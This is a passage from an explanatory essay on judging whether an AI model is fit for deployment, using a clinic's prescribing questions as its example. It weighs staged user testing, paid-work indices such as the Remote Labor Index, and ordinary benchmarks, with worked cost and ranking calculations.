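4. Decide which assumptions about people and outcomes matter most and lack evidence from earlier research.
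5. Test those assumptions in a behavioural study or a randomised trial.

In the last stage, the clinic could give some doctors the model's advice and others only the guideline, then compare their choices. If doctors tended to overlook the list of patients to exempt, the clinic could also change the process, for example by adding a reminder to the prescribing form.

Raman and colleagues answer the objection that this costs too much by noting that the early stages need only a few samples. A few samples can miss important cases, though. If one in ten of the clinic's questions concerns patients with weakened immune systems, a random sample of 20 has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of including no such questions. The final stage can also take so long that the model is replaced before it ends. Some evidence, such as records of how the manager asks questions, will still apply to the next model, but doctors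 may rely on its answers more or less than before.

The procedure can also end too soon. Raman and colleagues suggest that users can safely deploy a model once its performance in practice is close to its benchmark performance. But a model that is right 56% of the time in both settings meets that condition and may still be worse than calling a pharmacist, so the clinic also needs to compare the model with its alternatives. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the cards improve decisions about deployment.

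### Paid work as a test

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does include such a comparison. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid for, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newer runs also used better agent software, so the rise to 15.8% reflects improvements in both the models and the software.

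For a client, the value of a success rate depends on the cost of checking the work. Suppose a professional charges $500 for a project, and the client hires one whenever the AI's version isn't good enough. Trying the AI first saves money on average if

cost of the AI's attempt + cost of checking it < success rate × $500

The client can spend at most $12.50 on the attempt and the check if the success rate is 2.5%, and about $206 if it is 41.3%. An agent that fails on most projects can therefore be worth using if the client can recognise a failure cheaply.

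Advice is usually harder to check than finished work. A client who orders a short animation can watch it to see whether it follows the instructions. A pharmacist checking a recommendation for five days of antibiotics would have to read the trial and the guideline, which is most of the work the clinic hoped to save. If the manager accepts the advice without checking it, any mistake may not show until patients relapse, and perhaps not even then, because some patients relapse on any treatment.

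The client has also already made the main decision, which is what to order. The clinic's manager is still choosing what to do, and a professional-looking report could leave out the fact that should determine that choice. A high score on the index is therefore good evidence that an agent could prepare the clinic's patient leaflet once the doctors have chosen a protocol, but much weaker evidence that it can choose the protocol.

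### The case for ordinary benchmarks

All these alternatives take more effort than an ordinary benchmark, so defenders of benchmarks can argue strongly for them. Once a benchmark exists, anyone can run it on a new model within hours, at little cost and without putting patients at risk. Other researchers can repeat the test with the same questions and look for errors. Trials can't keep up with new models, so a clinic that relied only on trials would know most about models it would no longer choose.

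Benchmarks are also useful for ruling models out. If 20 of 100 available models are fit for the clinic's purpose, a benchmark that passes 95% of the fit models and 40% of the others would rule out 48 unfit models and one fit model.

| Result | Fit | Unfit | Share that are fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 19 | 32 | 37% |
| Fail | 1 | 48 | 2% |

A model that passes is still more likely to be unfit than fit, but one that fails is almost certainly unfit. The clinic can therefore drop 49 models, losing one good one, and use its limited time to test the rest more carefully. Raman and colleagues accept this role for benchmarks, which they call necessary but not sufficient. They also accept that benchmarks represent real use well in fields such as coding, where a program can run the model's work and check it.

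This defence works as long as fit models rarely fail the benchmark, but some fail for reasons that don't matter to the user. On *MA-Bench*, a content filter cut off 9 of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs. The model scored 0.43 with those briefs included and 0.51 without them, and the higher score is about level with Claude Opus 5. The interruptions matter to a military planner but probably not to a clinic. Similarly, a minimum accuracy could exclude a model that often says "I don't know" in favour of one that guesses.

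### Do benchmark scores predict realistic work?

There is little direct evidence on this question. Anthropic's results allow a small comparison, because they include four models tested on both ordinary benchmarks and the Remote Labor Index.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions, with tools) | 74.2% | 57.2–67.7% |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, graded by rubric) | 66.1% | 52.0–61.5% |
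| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 17.9–21.3% |

Claude Fable 5.2 came first on all three tests, so a buyer who looked only at the academic questions would have chosen the model that did best on paid projects. The scores were less helpful for comparing the other models. The model with the lowest scores on the first two tests scored 20.8% on the index, slightly higher than the 17.9% scored by a model that had beaten it by more than eight points on both.

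The academic and rubric scores also gave little indication of how large the lead on paid projects would be. One possible reason is that a client needs every part of a project to be good enough. If a project has ten independent requirements and an agent has an 85% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all ten is 20%. Raising the chance for each requirement to 91.5% doubles the overall chance to 41%. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows why a small difference on a rubric could matter a great deal to a client.

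In *Herculean*, Peng and colleagues ranked the same 30 systems on trading, hedging, writing market reports and auditing company accounts. Kendall's rank correlation between pairs of these tasks ranged from −0.23 to 0.38, so a system's rank on one task was a poor guide to its rank on another. Zhu's leaderboard analysis found much closer agreement between benchmarks. Chance may explain some of the difference, because it strongly affects three months of trading results and lowers the correlation even if skill carries over. The only statistically reliable agreement was between the rankings for market reports and auditing, which depend less on market movements.
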